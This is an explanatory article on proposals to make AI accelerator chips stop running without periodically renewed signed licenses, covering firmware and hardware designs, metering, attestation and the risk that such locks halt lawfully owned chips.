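# Fail-closed hardware licensing for AI accelerators and its availability risks

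## What hardware licensing is and why it has been proposed

Hardware licensing is a proposed way of governing artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips it runs on. A chip would work only while it held a current license, a short digitally signed message that lets that particular chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of computing. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until a new one arrived. The proposals concern accelerators, which are chips specialized for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that fill data centers. The authority, which decides on the licenses and signs them, could be a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of governments.

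*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample license that allows one chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. At an illustrative speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second, the license would last about 6.8 days, so an accelerator in a company's data center would need a new one roughly every week.

In most weeks the owner notices nothing, because the next license is already in the chip's memory when the old one runs out. If no license arrives one week, the chip uses up its allowance, checks for an unused license and halts when there is none. In Petrie's design, the owner then gets an error message reporting that the chip has no licenses and requesting more, and the chip will not compute until it has a valid one. The chip is not broken, and the message is the same whether the authority refused the license, a cable failed on the way,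 or someone in the office forgot to send the request.

The chip tells a real license from a fake one by checking its digital signature. The authority computes the signature from the text of the license and a very large secret number, the signing key. The chip holds a matching number, the public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one. The check fails if anyone without the signing key changes even one character of the license or writes a new license.

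An owner who could replace the software that performs this check could remove the check. That software is part of the firmware, the low-level program stored in a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Secure boot protects the firmware. When the chip powers on, it verifies that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and will not start without it. Personal computers already have this feature, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats chip licensing as closely related to it.

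A genuine license is a file, so anyone can copy it. Some designs address this with a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a new random number, and the authority signs a license that is valid only for that number. A license from last week then fails because it doesn't match the chip's current number.

Engineers classify locks by what they do when something fails. An electric lock on a fire exit is fail-open, meaning that it releases when the power fails so that people aren't trapped inside. A bank vault is fail-closed. It stays shut in a power cut so that the failure doesn't leave it open. A licensed accelerator is also fail-closed, because the chip stops if its authorization is missing or if it cannot check that authorization.

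### Why the license lapses

An alternative is to let the chip run normally until the authority sends an "off" command. This would disrupt ordinary users less, but the people it is meant to stop could block the command. Someone who has stolen an accelerator can disconnect it from the internet and put it in a room that blocks radio signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives this as the reason for building a "deadman's switch", named after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move.

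Blocking a message is easier than forging a signed one, so a deadman's switch halts the chip unless it receives a signed message. To keep a stolen chip running, a thief would have to forge that message by stealing the signing key or breaking the cryptography. Disconnecting the chip would only make it halt sooner.

Most of the literature calls this offline licensing. The name is slightly misleading because the chip still depends on an outside party, although it doesn't need a constant connection to that party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* describes using a physical drive to deliver a license to an isolated chip. Petrie's 2024 design would let the owner of such chips collect their identity numbers and apply for licenses by email.

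Licenses that lapse also take time to stop a chip. If a chip renews its license every Sunday night and the authority decides on Monday morning to cut it off, the chip runs for most of another week. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presents this enforcement delay almost as a virtue. It says offline licensing gives no "at-will remote shutdown capability" and does not call for one, preferring control that the user can predict. The authority indeed cannot stop a chip immediately, but over a month the distinction matters less, because it can stop the chip by not renewing the license.

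### Export licenses, location checks and kill switches

The word "license" can be confusing because the same policy debate also involves export licenses. An export license is a government's permission to ship a controlled product abroad, granted to a company by an official, usually before the product leaves. The digital license is a message that the chip itself reads repeatedly for as long as it is in service. O'Gara and colleagues state that the two are unrelated, but policy could still link them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests early firmware versions of an operating license for exported chips, tied to the terms on which the government allowed the export.

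Location checks limit where a chip could be. The chip exchanges timed messages with servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. A government can use this to confirm that a chip is not in China, for example. The check doesn't disable the chip by itself, but passing it can be made a condition of license renewal, so that a chip that fails has no valid license once its current one expires.

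Hardware licensing also differs from shutting down an AI model. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. That duty falls on a developer and concerns a particular system, whereas a lapsed license stops a chip and whatever it is running, whether a dangerous model or a weather simulation.

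The vocabulary of hardware licensing overlaps with that of AI "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) describes possible switches at each layer of the AI "stack", the hardware, software and services on which a model depends. A license that lapses would be one way to build a switch at the hardware layer. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) complains that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The design of a licensing scheme determines what is shut off, but leaves the questions of who and when to the licensing authority.

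### Where the idea came from

Hardware licensing grew out of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department broadly restricted the sale of AI chips to China. A year later its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, tightened them. It kept the China-wide license requirements, adjusted the technical parameters that determine which chips they cover, and added measures against circumvention.

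Enforcement remained weak because the export controls act at the point of sale, and officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip afterwards. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler moved 2,400 AI chips to China through Malaysia. A Malaysian shell company bought the chips through a reseller, and the smuggler placed them in a data center there for inspectors to see before sending them on. It can take investigators years to expose a shell company that was set up in hours or days for a few thousand dollars.

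In the October 2023 rule, BIS also asked the public for technical solutions, including "hardware-based" ones, that would limit the training of large AI models with worrying capabilities, and said that chips with such features could be exempt from the controls. Its example was a limit on communication rather than a license. Accelerators in a set of up to perhaps 256 could exchange data freely with each other, but data crossing the set's boundary would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction.

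Two papers proposed hardware licensing in January 2024. On January 8, CNAS described "operating licenses", under which a dedicated security module on the chip would require a periodically renewed license key, much as some commercial software does. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key. On January 18, the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), whose subtitle repeats the wording of the BIS request almost exactly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that in the RAND version, a GPU whose license expires falls to 1% of its computing performance.

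Petrie's first design, from the same year, was an attempt to find the simplest version that might be added to existing chips through a firmware update. The stronger versions, built into the silicon, are further off. Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms lists hardware off-switches among those that still require research and development, meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

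### What licensing is supposed to achieve

Most of the proposals give theft and smuggling as the first reasons for licensing. A stolen accelerator would become useless once it used up its allowance, which also makes it less worth stealing. Licensing is less effective against smuggling than it looks, because a smuggler with a convincing shell company can keep applying for licenses in the company's name, and the authority will keep signing them until it learns the truth. Petrie acknowledges that smuggled chips would need false applications, and that the authority would cut them off once an inspection found them missing. Licensing supplements existing controls by giving the authority a recurring chance to refuse, but the authority needs information from elsewhere to use that chance well, which is why CNAS pairs licensing with location checks.

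A second purpose is to enforce agreements between governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a regulator or another party to a treaty could sign the licenses, and could renew them only if the chip reported its activity, location or compliance with agreed limits. O'Gara and colleagues expect this would make each side more confident that the other was keeping the agreement. CNAS suggests that an authority could also refuse to renew a chip's license until the owner installed the latest security update, so that known flaws would be fixed on chips already in use.

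Licensing has also been proposed as a way to halt AI development in an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* calls offline licensing a "controllable pause button" with which governments or international bodies could halt large-scale AI development even after the hardware is in place. Petrie similarly suggests that regulators could withhold new licenses from everyone if a frontier model turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. The effectiveness of such a halt depends on the enforcement delay. With weekly licenses and no stockpile, the last chip stops a week after the decision, but withholding new licenses does very little if owners already hold a year's worth.

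The emergency halt also burdens lawful users the most. It works only if nearly every powerful accelerator needs continual permission to run, including those held by people under no suspicion, whereas catching smugglers requires licenses only for chips at risk of diversion.

### Availability and the central conflict

Availability is the share of time that a system works when someone needs it. An availability of 99.9% over a year of 8,760 hours allows just under nine hours of downtime. Suppose a chip with a weekly license always renews at the last moment, and one of its 52 renewals in a year comes a day late. The chip loses 24 hours, so its availability for the year is at most 99.7%, even if the hardware never fails.

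The more chips an installation has, the more license renewals can fail. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 chips. With weekly licenses, 100,000 chips need 5.2 million renewals a year. If one renewal in ten thousand failed, about ten chips would stop every week. A data center can plan for that, since chips fail for ordinary reasons too. A fault at the licensing authority is much harder to plan for, because it would affect all data centers at once, and every chip in them as its license came due.

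The table compares a chip that waits for an "off" signal with one that needs a renewed license.

| Situation | Chip that waits for an "off" signal | Chip that needs a renewed license |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful owner, renewal works | Runs | Runs |
| Lawful owner, renewal fails | Runs | Stops when its allowance is used up |
| Stolen chip, still connected | Stops when the signal arrives | Stops when its allowance is used up |
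| Stolen chip, shielded or disconnected | Runs | Stops when its allowance is used up |

The license does well in the last row and badly in the second for the same reason, which is that the chip treats a missing renewal as a refusal. A lawful chip whose renewal has failed and a stolen chip in a shielded room both receive no message. Even a more sophisticated chip would need trustworthy information from outside to tell the two situations apart, and neither chip is receiving any, so the rule that stops a smuggler also stops the lawful user.

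Petrie's 2025 paper sets the goal of preventing unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, and requires that nobody be able to exploit the mechanism to block legitimate use. In case the network is cut, it proposes licenses that stay valid for days, long enough to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

That remedy also helps thieves. A chip with a week's allowance left can keep running through an outage of up to a week, but if it is stolen at that point, the thief can also use it for up to a week. Shortening the license would limit the thief's use, but the chip would then survive only shorter outages.

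## How a chip checks a license and counts its use

How long a licensed chip keeps working during an outage depends on how it counts its use and how much of that count it keeps when the power goes off. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes the check in enough detail to follow each step. The design needs no new circuitry. It relies on secure boot and a small amount of memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite.

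### The license check in firmware

Once secure boot has verified the firmware, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its memory for a stored license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own, so that one chip's license will not run another chip.
3. It compares the license ID, which works as a serial number, with the highest one it has used before. The new number must be higher.
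4. It checks that the allowance makes sense. A negative number, for example, fails.
5. It checks the signature with the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware.
6. It records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
7. It runs normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

The chip records a license as used before it does any work under it. If it waited until the allowance ran out, an owner could switch the chip off shortly before then and reuse the same license. However, recording first also means that a lawful owner loses the unused part of the allowance whenever the power fails.

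The serial number rule is also strict. It saves memory because the chip stores only one number instead of a list of every license it has used. But if an owner's software loads license 12 before license 11, the chip will never accept license 11, and the owner loses about a week of computing.

Secure boot alone would still accept old firmware that predates licensing, because the manufacturer signed it too. Petrie's proposal therefore also needs rollback protection, in which the chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run, and that number can only go up.

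Petrie's sample license is defined only by a number of clock cycles, so how long it lasts depends on the chip's clock speed. It would last 6.8 days at the illustrative speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second and about 9.6 days at 1.2 billion. An owner who wants to know when a chip will stop therefore has to track its clock speed as well as the date.

### Choosing what to count

A license can limit a chip's use by many different measures. O'Gara and colleagues list several, adapted from RAND's 2024 report: uses of the arithmetic units that multiply matrices, data moved to and from memory, data exchanged with other chips, energy, and clock cycles. Arithmetic and data traffic partly indicate the kind of work a chip is doing. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, suggests that many of them are training or running one model together. Energy and clock cycles show only how heavily the owner is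 using the chip.

Petrie chose clock cycles for four reasons. They are the closest stand-in for time in use, which is easy to write regulations about. The aim was to switch chips on or off, so finer control was unnecessary. All AI chips can count cycles. A chip also probably has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

Because the meter doesn't identify workloads, lawful users don't risk having a weather simulation misclassified as a forbidden training run. For the same reason, Petrie expects the firmware to be simpler to engineer than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other workloads.

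The clock also runs while the chip is idle, so a chip left powered on all weekend still uses up its license, though more slowly if it lowers its clock speed. Counting arithmetic operations instead would avoid this waste, but a thief could then stretch one license over months by using a stolen chip sparingly, which would make the length of the enforcement delay unpredictable.

A license could also expire on a calendar date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a real-time clock on the chip, because an expiry date stops owners from saving up licenses for later use. Such a license would run down even while the chip was in a warehouse or being repaired. The clock would also be one more part that could fail. O'Gara and colleagues list deleting the chip's licensing or identification keys as one possible response to an abnormal reading from the clock's sensors. If the real cause were a worn-out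 sensor, a lawful owner could lose both the current license and the means of getting more.

Whatever unit the meter counts, it has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Today's accelerators already count most of these quantities for debugging and performance tuning, but users can reset those counters. Petrie suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree. This protects the meter only if a mismatch carries a penalty, such as Petrie's example of voiding the rest of the current license. A lawfully used chip with one faulty counter would also produce a mismatch and lose the rest of its license.

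### What a restart costs

In the firmware design, the unused part of a license disappears when the chip loses power. The chip records that it has used license 11, but not how much of it was left, so it has to load license 12 when it restarts. Petrie acknowledges this loss and says that avoiding it would require memory that the chip can rewrite often but that nobody else can write to.

With the sample license, a chip that loses power at a random moment forfeits half a license on average, or about 3.4 days of computing. That is tolerable if another license is waiting in memory, and Petrie recommends storing several. But restarts can use up stored licenses much faster than computing does. A chip that has just begun one license and has three more stored has enough for 27 days. If an unstable power supply restarts it three times in an afternoon, it will be on its last license, with at most 6.8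 days left, and a fourth restart would stop it.

So the nominal license reserve overstates how long the chip can run without a network connection. Four licenses cover 27 days only if the power stays on throughout, and the storms and equipment failures that cut off a network often cut the power too.

O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to keep a count through a power failure. A chip could copy its meter to permanent memory once an hour, and a capacitor, which stores a little electrical charge, could power a final copy as the supply fails. With the hourly copy alone, at most an hour's use would go unrecorded. Copying on every cycle would wear out the memory. The designer also has to decide how to treat the unrecorded hour. Counting it as used takes a little licensed use from the owner at every restart, while ignoring it gives free computing to anyone who keeps cutting the power.

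Petrie prefers to record used licenses by burning microscopic fuses on the chip, which nobody can restore. This limits how many licenses the chip can accept in its life, because it may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If it had 100 and burned one for each license, 100 licenses of 6.8 days each would last less than two years, and every restart would shorten that further. Petrie proposes making each license larger so that the chip needs fewer. However, the chip would then lose more licensed use at each power failure, and the enforcement delay would be longer.

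A chip without suitable memory could request permission from the authority each time it started. It would send a request containing random data, which the authority would sign and return. This prevents the reuse of old licenses without requiring the chip to store a record of them, but the chip could not start while cut off from the authority. Petrie's next design applies the same idea to thousands of places on a single chip.

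### Thousands of checks on one chip

Firmware checks the license in one place, and an expert with physical access to the chip may be able to defeat that check. Petrie's 2025 design instead builds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or switching data left or right. If even a few of these parts stop working, the chip produces wrong results, so a thief would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

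Each block renews its permission separately. It generates a random nonce and sends it to the authority, usually through the owner's computers. The authority signs a license for that nonce and sends it back. The block checks the signature with a public key the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit, then adds the licensed amount to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits, and the block stops doing its work when the allowance reaches zero.

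Petrie estimates that each block would fit within 40,000 transistors. A published circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the remaining 4,000 cover the random number generator and other parts. Ten thousand blocks would then contain 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center accelerator.

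Each nonce is 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. If a block ever repeated a nonce, the owner could reuse the license that went with it. To show how unlikely this is, Petrie estimates how many licenses an authority might sign, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day for five years. The paper prints the result as 36 × 10¹², but those factors multiply to about 3.65 × 10¹². The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected figure and about 1 in 10²⁵ with the printed one.

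Restarts disrupt lawful users more in this design than in the firmware design. As in the firmware design, the chip loses its unused allowance, because every block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. But here the chip also cannot store a spare license, because the authority can sign a license only after the block has generated its nonce. If a storm cut both the power and the network at a data center and the power came back first, chips with the 2024 firmware could load their stored licenses and resume work. Chips with security blocks would have to wait for the network, or for someone to carry the nonces out and the licenses back by hand.

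Traffic grows with the number of blocks. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces per renewal, which is consistent with a chip that has roughly a thousand blocks. Petrie also notes that this outgoing data may worry operators who keep their data centers disconnected to prevent leaks. If a cluster of 100,000 such chips lost power, the authority would have to sign 100 million nonces before the whole cluster was working again.

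Petrie also sketches blocks that would still work if the cryptography failed. One version holds 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each license reveals 50 of them. Petrie budgets for about 100 licenses over five years, which would reveal at most half of the secret. Monthly renewal uses 60 of those licenses and leaves 40 for restarts, or eight a year. An owner whose unreliable power supply caused more restarts than that would force the authority to choose between weakening the lock and refusing a lawful chip.

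### One guarded processor

The other main approach puts the check in a single well-protected component. The security module that CNAS proposed blocks the chip unless its firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require an operating license, that license is current. A lawful owner can therefore lose the use of the chip if a license does not arrive or if the owner misses an update, perhaps because the manufacturer's update service is down.

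*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version, known as FlexHEG, which places a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world. This processor is a small general-purpose computer, ideally with a published design, that would see the data and instructions going to and from the chip. It would enforce almost any rule that its owner or a group of governments loads into it, such as a license requirement or a limit on the size of a training run. It could also block the chip if the owner failed to install a firmware update at set intervals, for example every three months.

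Because one processor now provides all the protection, a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds it and the AI chip. If sensors detect an intrusion, the system erases the secret keys and can also be set to permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses.

A false alarm is much worse than an expired license, because a new license cannot repair blown fuses. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version with a battery that keeps the sensors working when the main power is off. If the battery also fails, the system treats this as tampering and permanently disables the accelerator, so a lawful chip left too long in storage could be lost. The 2024 proposal requires that the rate of false alarms be tolerable and that attackers be unable to trigger the tamper response on many chips at once. The 2025 version keeps the tamper response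 separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Ansari compares these designs and notes that an enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks but creates a single point of failure. Ansari treats this mainly as a security problem, but it is equally an availability problem. If an accelerator's only connection to the outside world runs through the guarantee processor and that processor breaks, the owner can't use the accelerator.

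As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* buying several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and following the majority result. They propose this to guard against a hidden backdoor in one processor, but voting also protects against ordinary breakdowns. If each of three processors had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and any one failure could stop the chip, the chance of a stoppage would be about 3%. If at least two had to fail, it would be about 0.03%. Petrie and Aarne warn that more processors may also give a saboteur more opportunities to stop the chip through one compromised unit, so the benefit depends on whether the vote can overrule that unit.

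### Faults that stop a lawful chip

Each security block controls something the chip needs, so the chip works only if all the blocks work. This makes the design hard to defeat, but it also means that one broken block can stop a lawful chip. Petrie recognizes that flaws in the blocks could do this and expects the usual chip design and testing methods to control the risk.

That expectation is reasonable for random manufacturing defects. The blocks contain only about 0.5% of the chip's transistors, so if every transistor is equally likely to be defective, about 0.5% of defects will be in the blocks. A factory test can also catch a block that never worked.

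Design errors are more serious, because the manufacturer copies the same circuit thousands of times onto every chip it sells. An error that appears only under unusual conditions, such as a counter that misbehaves after several years of renewals, could pass the factory test and later stop a whole generation of accelerators within a short period. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on one chip so that a single weakness does not compromise every block. The mixture increases the risk to availability, because a chip that needs every type of block to work will stop if any one design contains such an error.

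If the error is in firmware, the manufacturer can correct it by sending out a new version, possibly within days. But if an update contains a bug that halts lawful chips, and the chips have already raised their minimum version number, rollback protection prevents their owners from returning to the version that worked. They have to wait for a corrected one.

If the faulty part is built into the silicon, it can't be corrected remotely, so the owner has to replace the chip or do without it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They made the estimate to show how slowly built-in governance hardware would spread, but a corrected version of faulty hardware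 would face many of the same delays.

Firmware is quicker to deploy than a hardwired block and easier to fix, since any mistake in a hardwired block is permanent. But someone who has the chip in hand can attack firmware more easily.

### How close the designs are to working

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take about three months to develop and a sturdier version about six. CNAS expected leading chip firms to need 18 months to four years of work on the hardware security for its module. These estimates cover engineering time and assume that the firms decide to do the work.

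Ansari's 2026 survey is more cautious. It rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means a production system or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" means engineers could build it without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has shown a clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more conservative rating.

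| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| License checks that build on security features already in commercial chips | Near-term |
| License checks that hold up against a government with the chip in its possession | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the hardware, such as security blocks | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors that verify claims about a chip's work | Requires R&D |
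| Disabling chips remotely by withholding renewal | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |

The first two rows concern the same mechanism and differ only in the assumed attacker. The mechanism needs much less security against a cooperative cloud company with a reputation to protect than against a hostile state with a laboratory. Petrie's optimism about firmware is therefore compatible with Ansari's caution about hardware. Petrie concedes that the firmware version is not fully secure and claims only that it could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive.

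By August 2024 a team was building a FlexHEG demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Such a demonstration can show that the parts work together, but not how often they would wrongly stop a chip in a data center with 100,000 chips.

### Whether the security must be nearly perfect

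Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, doubts that these mechanisms would stay secure for long. Rohlf argues that the implementation of a lock, in hardware or software, "must be near perfect to provide long term value". Attackers trying to get around export controls would invest far more than those who break into iPhones, and they would find and exploit any flaw. Flaws would be hard to fix because the adversary would already have the chips.

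CNAS's security module is supposed to deal with the repair problem by refusing to run until the owner installs the latest update. This works if the module is intact, but not against an owner who has already bypassed it, which is the case Rohlf has in mind.

However, Rohlf's standard is less absolute than "near perfect" suggests. Rohlf requires that an attack be extremely costly and that its cost rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A lock with a software flaw shared by all chips fails this test, because an attacker who finds the flaw once can use it on every chip. A lock that can be broken only through separate laboratory work on each chip could pass.

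Defenders of a computer system usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie, who proposed a chip-locking design in 2025, argues that locking can reverse this because an attacker has to get past every block on every chip without breaking anything. The argument is strong for physical tampering, which takes time and equipment for each circuit. It is weaker for a logical error that all the blocks share, and the design offers no protection if someone steals the authority's signing key.

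Ansari also questions whether 40,000 transistors are enough for a block, and calls the budget tight once it includes protection against the attacks that designers of bank cards and payment terminals already face. This is a gap in the published design, but probably not a fatal one. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still use only about 2.5% of an H100's transistors. The extra design and testing would be a greater burden, and more complicated blocks would be more likely to contain errors that stop lawful chips.

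Ansari disagrees with Rohlf about what the lock is for. Ansari argues that against companies and well-funded criminals, the lock only has to make evasion cost more than compliance. Governments may be able to defeat any individual chip, so against them the lock has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. Ansari compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, which aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material and do not have to make it impossible. This only works if inspectors have access to the chips, so it suits a treaty between cooperating states better than a stolen chip in an unknown building.

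O'Gara and colleagues add that accelerators age quickly. If owners replace them every two or three years and each new generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to keep starting over. In December 2024, CNAS pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, the security component in iPhones and MacBooks, as a highly reliable mechanism of this general kind. Rohlf had already granted that the Secure Enclave has largely held up, but thinks the comparison fails because much more would be at stake with AI chips. The iPhone's record alone can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has attacked it with the resources that a government cut off from AI chips might use.

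Rohlf's remaining point is that, however good the lock is, an adversary will use comparable accelerators without one if they are available. These could be old chips or chips from a country outside the scheme.

If designers accept Rohlf's standard, the extra security will also disrupt lawful users. Many of the proposed defenses respond to signs of possible tampering. A mismatch between two meters cancels a license, and a disturbance at the enclosure can erase a key or destroy a chip. More sensitive detectors catch more attackers but also produce more false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate of false alarms could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 27 a day.

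## How the authority verifies a chip: remote attestation and location checks

Anyone who knows a chip's identity number could write a license request for it, so before signing, the authority may want proof that the request comes from a real accelerator running the approved firmware. Remote attestation can provide this proof by having the chip sign a report on its identity and software, which a distant party checks. A location check can then narrow down where the chip could be. Both checks help the authority refuse licenses to smugglers, but a lawful owner's chip can fail them even when it works properly.

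### What happens in an attestation

Some accelerators already perform attestation, though for the benefit of their users. A hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company may want to know, before it uploads patient records, that the GPUs are genuine and that nobody has altered their software. Nvidia offers a protected mode for such work, called confidential computing. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* shows the check on an H100:

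1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives the GPU a private key and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device.
2. The verifier, the software that carries out the check, sends the GPU a nonce so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The GPU measures itself. It computes short numbers from its firmware, its hardware settings and the low-level driver code it has loaded. Any change to these changes the numbers.
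4. The GPU puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with its private key.
5. The verifier traces the GPU's certificate back to Nvidia and asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked it, meaning withdrawn it before its end date.
6. The verifier checks the nonce, the driver and firmware versions, and the signature on the report.
7. The verifier obtains Nvidia's reference values, which are the measurements that an unaltered GPU with those versions should produce. They come in two signed files, one for the driver and one for the firmware.
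8. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. If they match, the GPU passes.

The two reference files have certificates of their own, so one attestation involves two files and three revocation checks.

Nvidia lets the customer decide which results count as a pass. The guide's short sample program accepts any machine that contains an Nvidia GPU and can produce a report from it. A longer sample policy has 28 conditions. Under licensing, the authority would decide instead, and an owner whose chip met 27 of the 28 conditions might not get a license.

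### What runs locally and what needs Nvidia

The GPU can produce its report without outside help, but checking the report usually requires a connection to Nvidia.

| Arrangement | Who checks the report | Source of reference values and revocation status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's cloud service | Nvidia | Nvidia's online services |
| Local verifier | Software on the user's machine | Nvidia's online services |
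| Trust Outpost | Software on the owner's premises | Copies stored on the premises |

Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the NRAS cloud service, which returns a signed token. Another party, such as a licensing authority, could accept this token as proof that the GPU passed attestation.

The local verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, according to Intel, whose own attestation service can use it. Using the local verifier removes only one of the live requests to Nvidia. At a site with no internet connection, the request for revocation status times out.

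Trust Outpost is meant for disconnected sites, and access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. Somebody also has to keep bringing in new copies to replace the stored ones, because Nvidia's *API Documentation* specifies a validity period for each answer from the revocation service. An authority that accepted older answers would let chips keep working through a longer outage, but it would also keep accepting chips whose certificates Nvidia had since revoked.

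In confidential mode, the GPU accepts no work until a user switches it to a "ready" state. Passing attestation doesn't switch it automatically. In Nvidia's newer software, the user or the system managing the machines must still give the command, and Google Cloud tells its customers to repeat it after every reboot. The GPU is therefore fail-closed when it starts, but its user decides when it can accept work. Outside confidential mode, the GPU needs no such command. A licensing scheme would have to make attestation compulsory and let the authority, rather than the user, decide when the GPU can accept work.

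Nvidia's monitoring service for data centers, Fleet Intelligence, is closer to what a regulator might want. Nvidia says the service attests GPUs daily or on demand and shows owners the results on a dashboard. The monitoring software is read-only, so a failed check produces a warning but doesn't stop the GPU. The service attests only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so owners of the older H100 can use its monitoring but not its attestation.

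### What licensing would use attestation for

Petrie's firmware lock works only on chips whose firmware contains it. Secure boot and rollback protection are supposed to ensure that the lock is present, and an attestation report would let the authority confirm this remotely. The same report would show whether the owner had installed the security updates that CNAS wants to make a condition of license renewal.

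Attestation could also expose license hoarding. An owner who applies for a license every week but leaves the chip switched off builds up licenses that will still work after the authority stops issuing them. The serial number rule doesn't prevent this. If the chip's signed report included the highest license ID it has used, the authority could compare that number with the last license it issued. For example, if the authority has issued licenses up to number 30 and the chip has used them only up to number 12, the owner holds 18 unused licenses. At 6.8 days each, they would last about four months, so the authority could wait before signing another.

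An unexpected number may have an innocent explanation, such as the chip having spent the summer in a warehouse. The number also shows only which licenses the chip has loaded, not how much work it did under them. Because every restart uses up a license in Petrie's design, a chip with an unstable power supply would use licenses fast enough to look suspicious. Chips with security blocks can't hoard licenses because they can't store spares.

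### Trusting a chip in its owner's hands

Commercial attestation mostly protects users against tampering with machines they use in someone else's building. In licensing, the suspected tamperer may own both the chip and the building. CNAS warns that designers of commercial hardware mechanisms don't typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and research published in 2025 showed that attackers with such access could break some attestation systems. If an attacker can extract a chip's private key, a valid signature no longer shows that the report came from that chip.

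*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying GPUs by their physical quirks instead of stored keys. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. If it failed to recognize GPUs as they aged, it would reject lawful chips. Petrie and colleagues propose stronger physical protection for the stored key.

A break in attestation would also harm lawful owners. If the authority learned that attackers could extract keys from one model of accelerator, it could reject reports from every chip of that model, and those chips would all stop working as their licenses ran out. Otherwise it would have to keep accepting reports it had little reason to trust.

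### How an honest chip can fail attestation

Nvidia has documented a repair that can make genuine GPUs fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, develop a fault in one of their memory channels. Nvidia can permanently switch off the channel by setting fuses on the chip, and the GPU then works normally, so the owner doesn't have to return it. But the repair also changes the hardware measurements in the attestation report. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a message about mismatched measurements.

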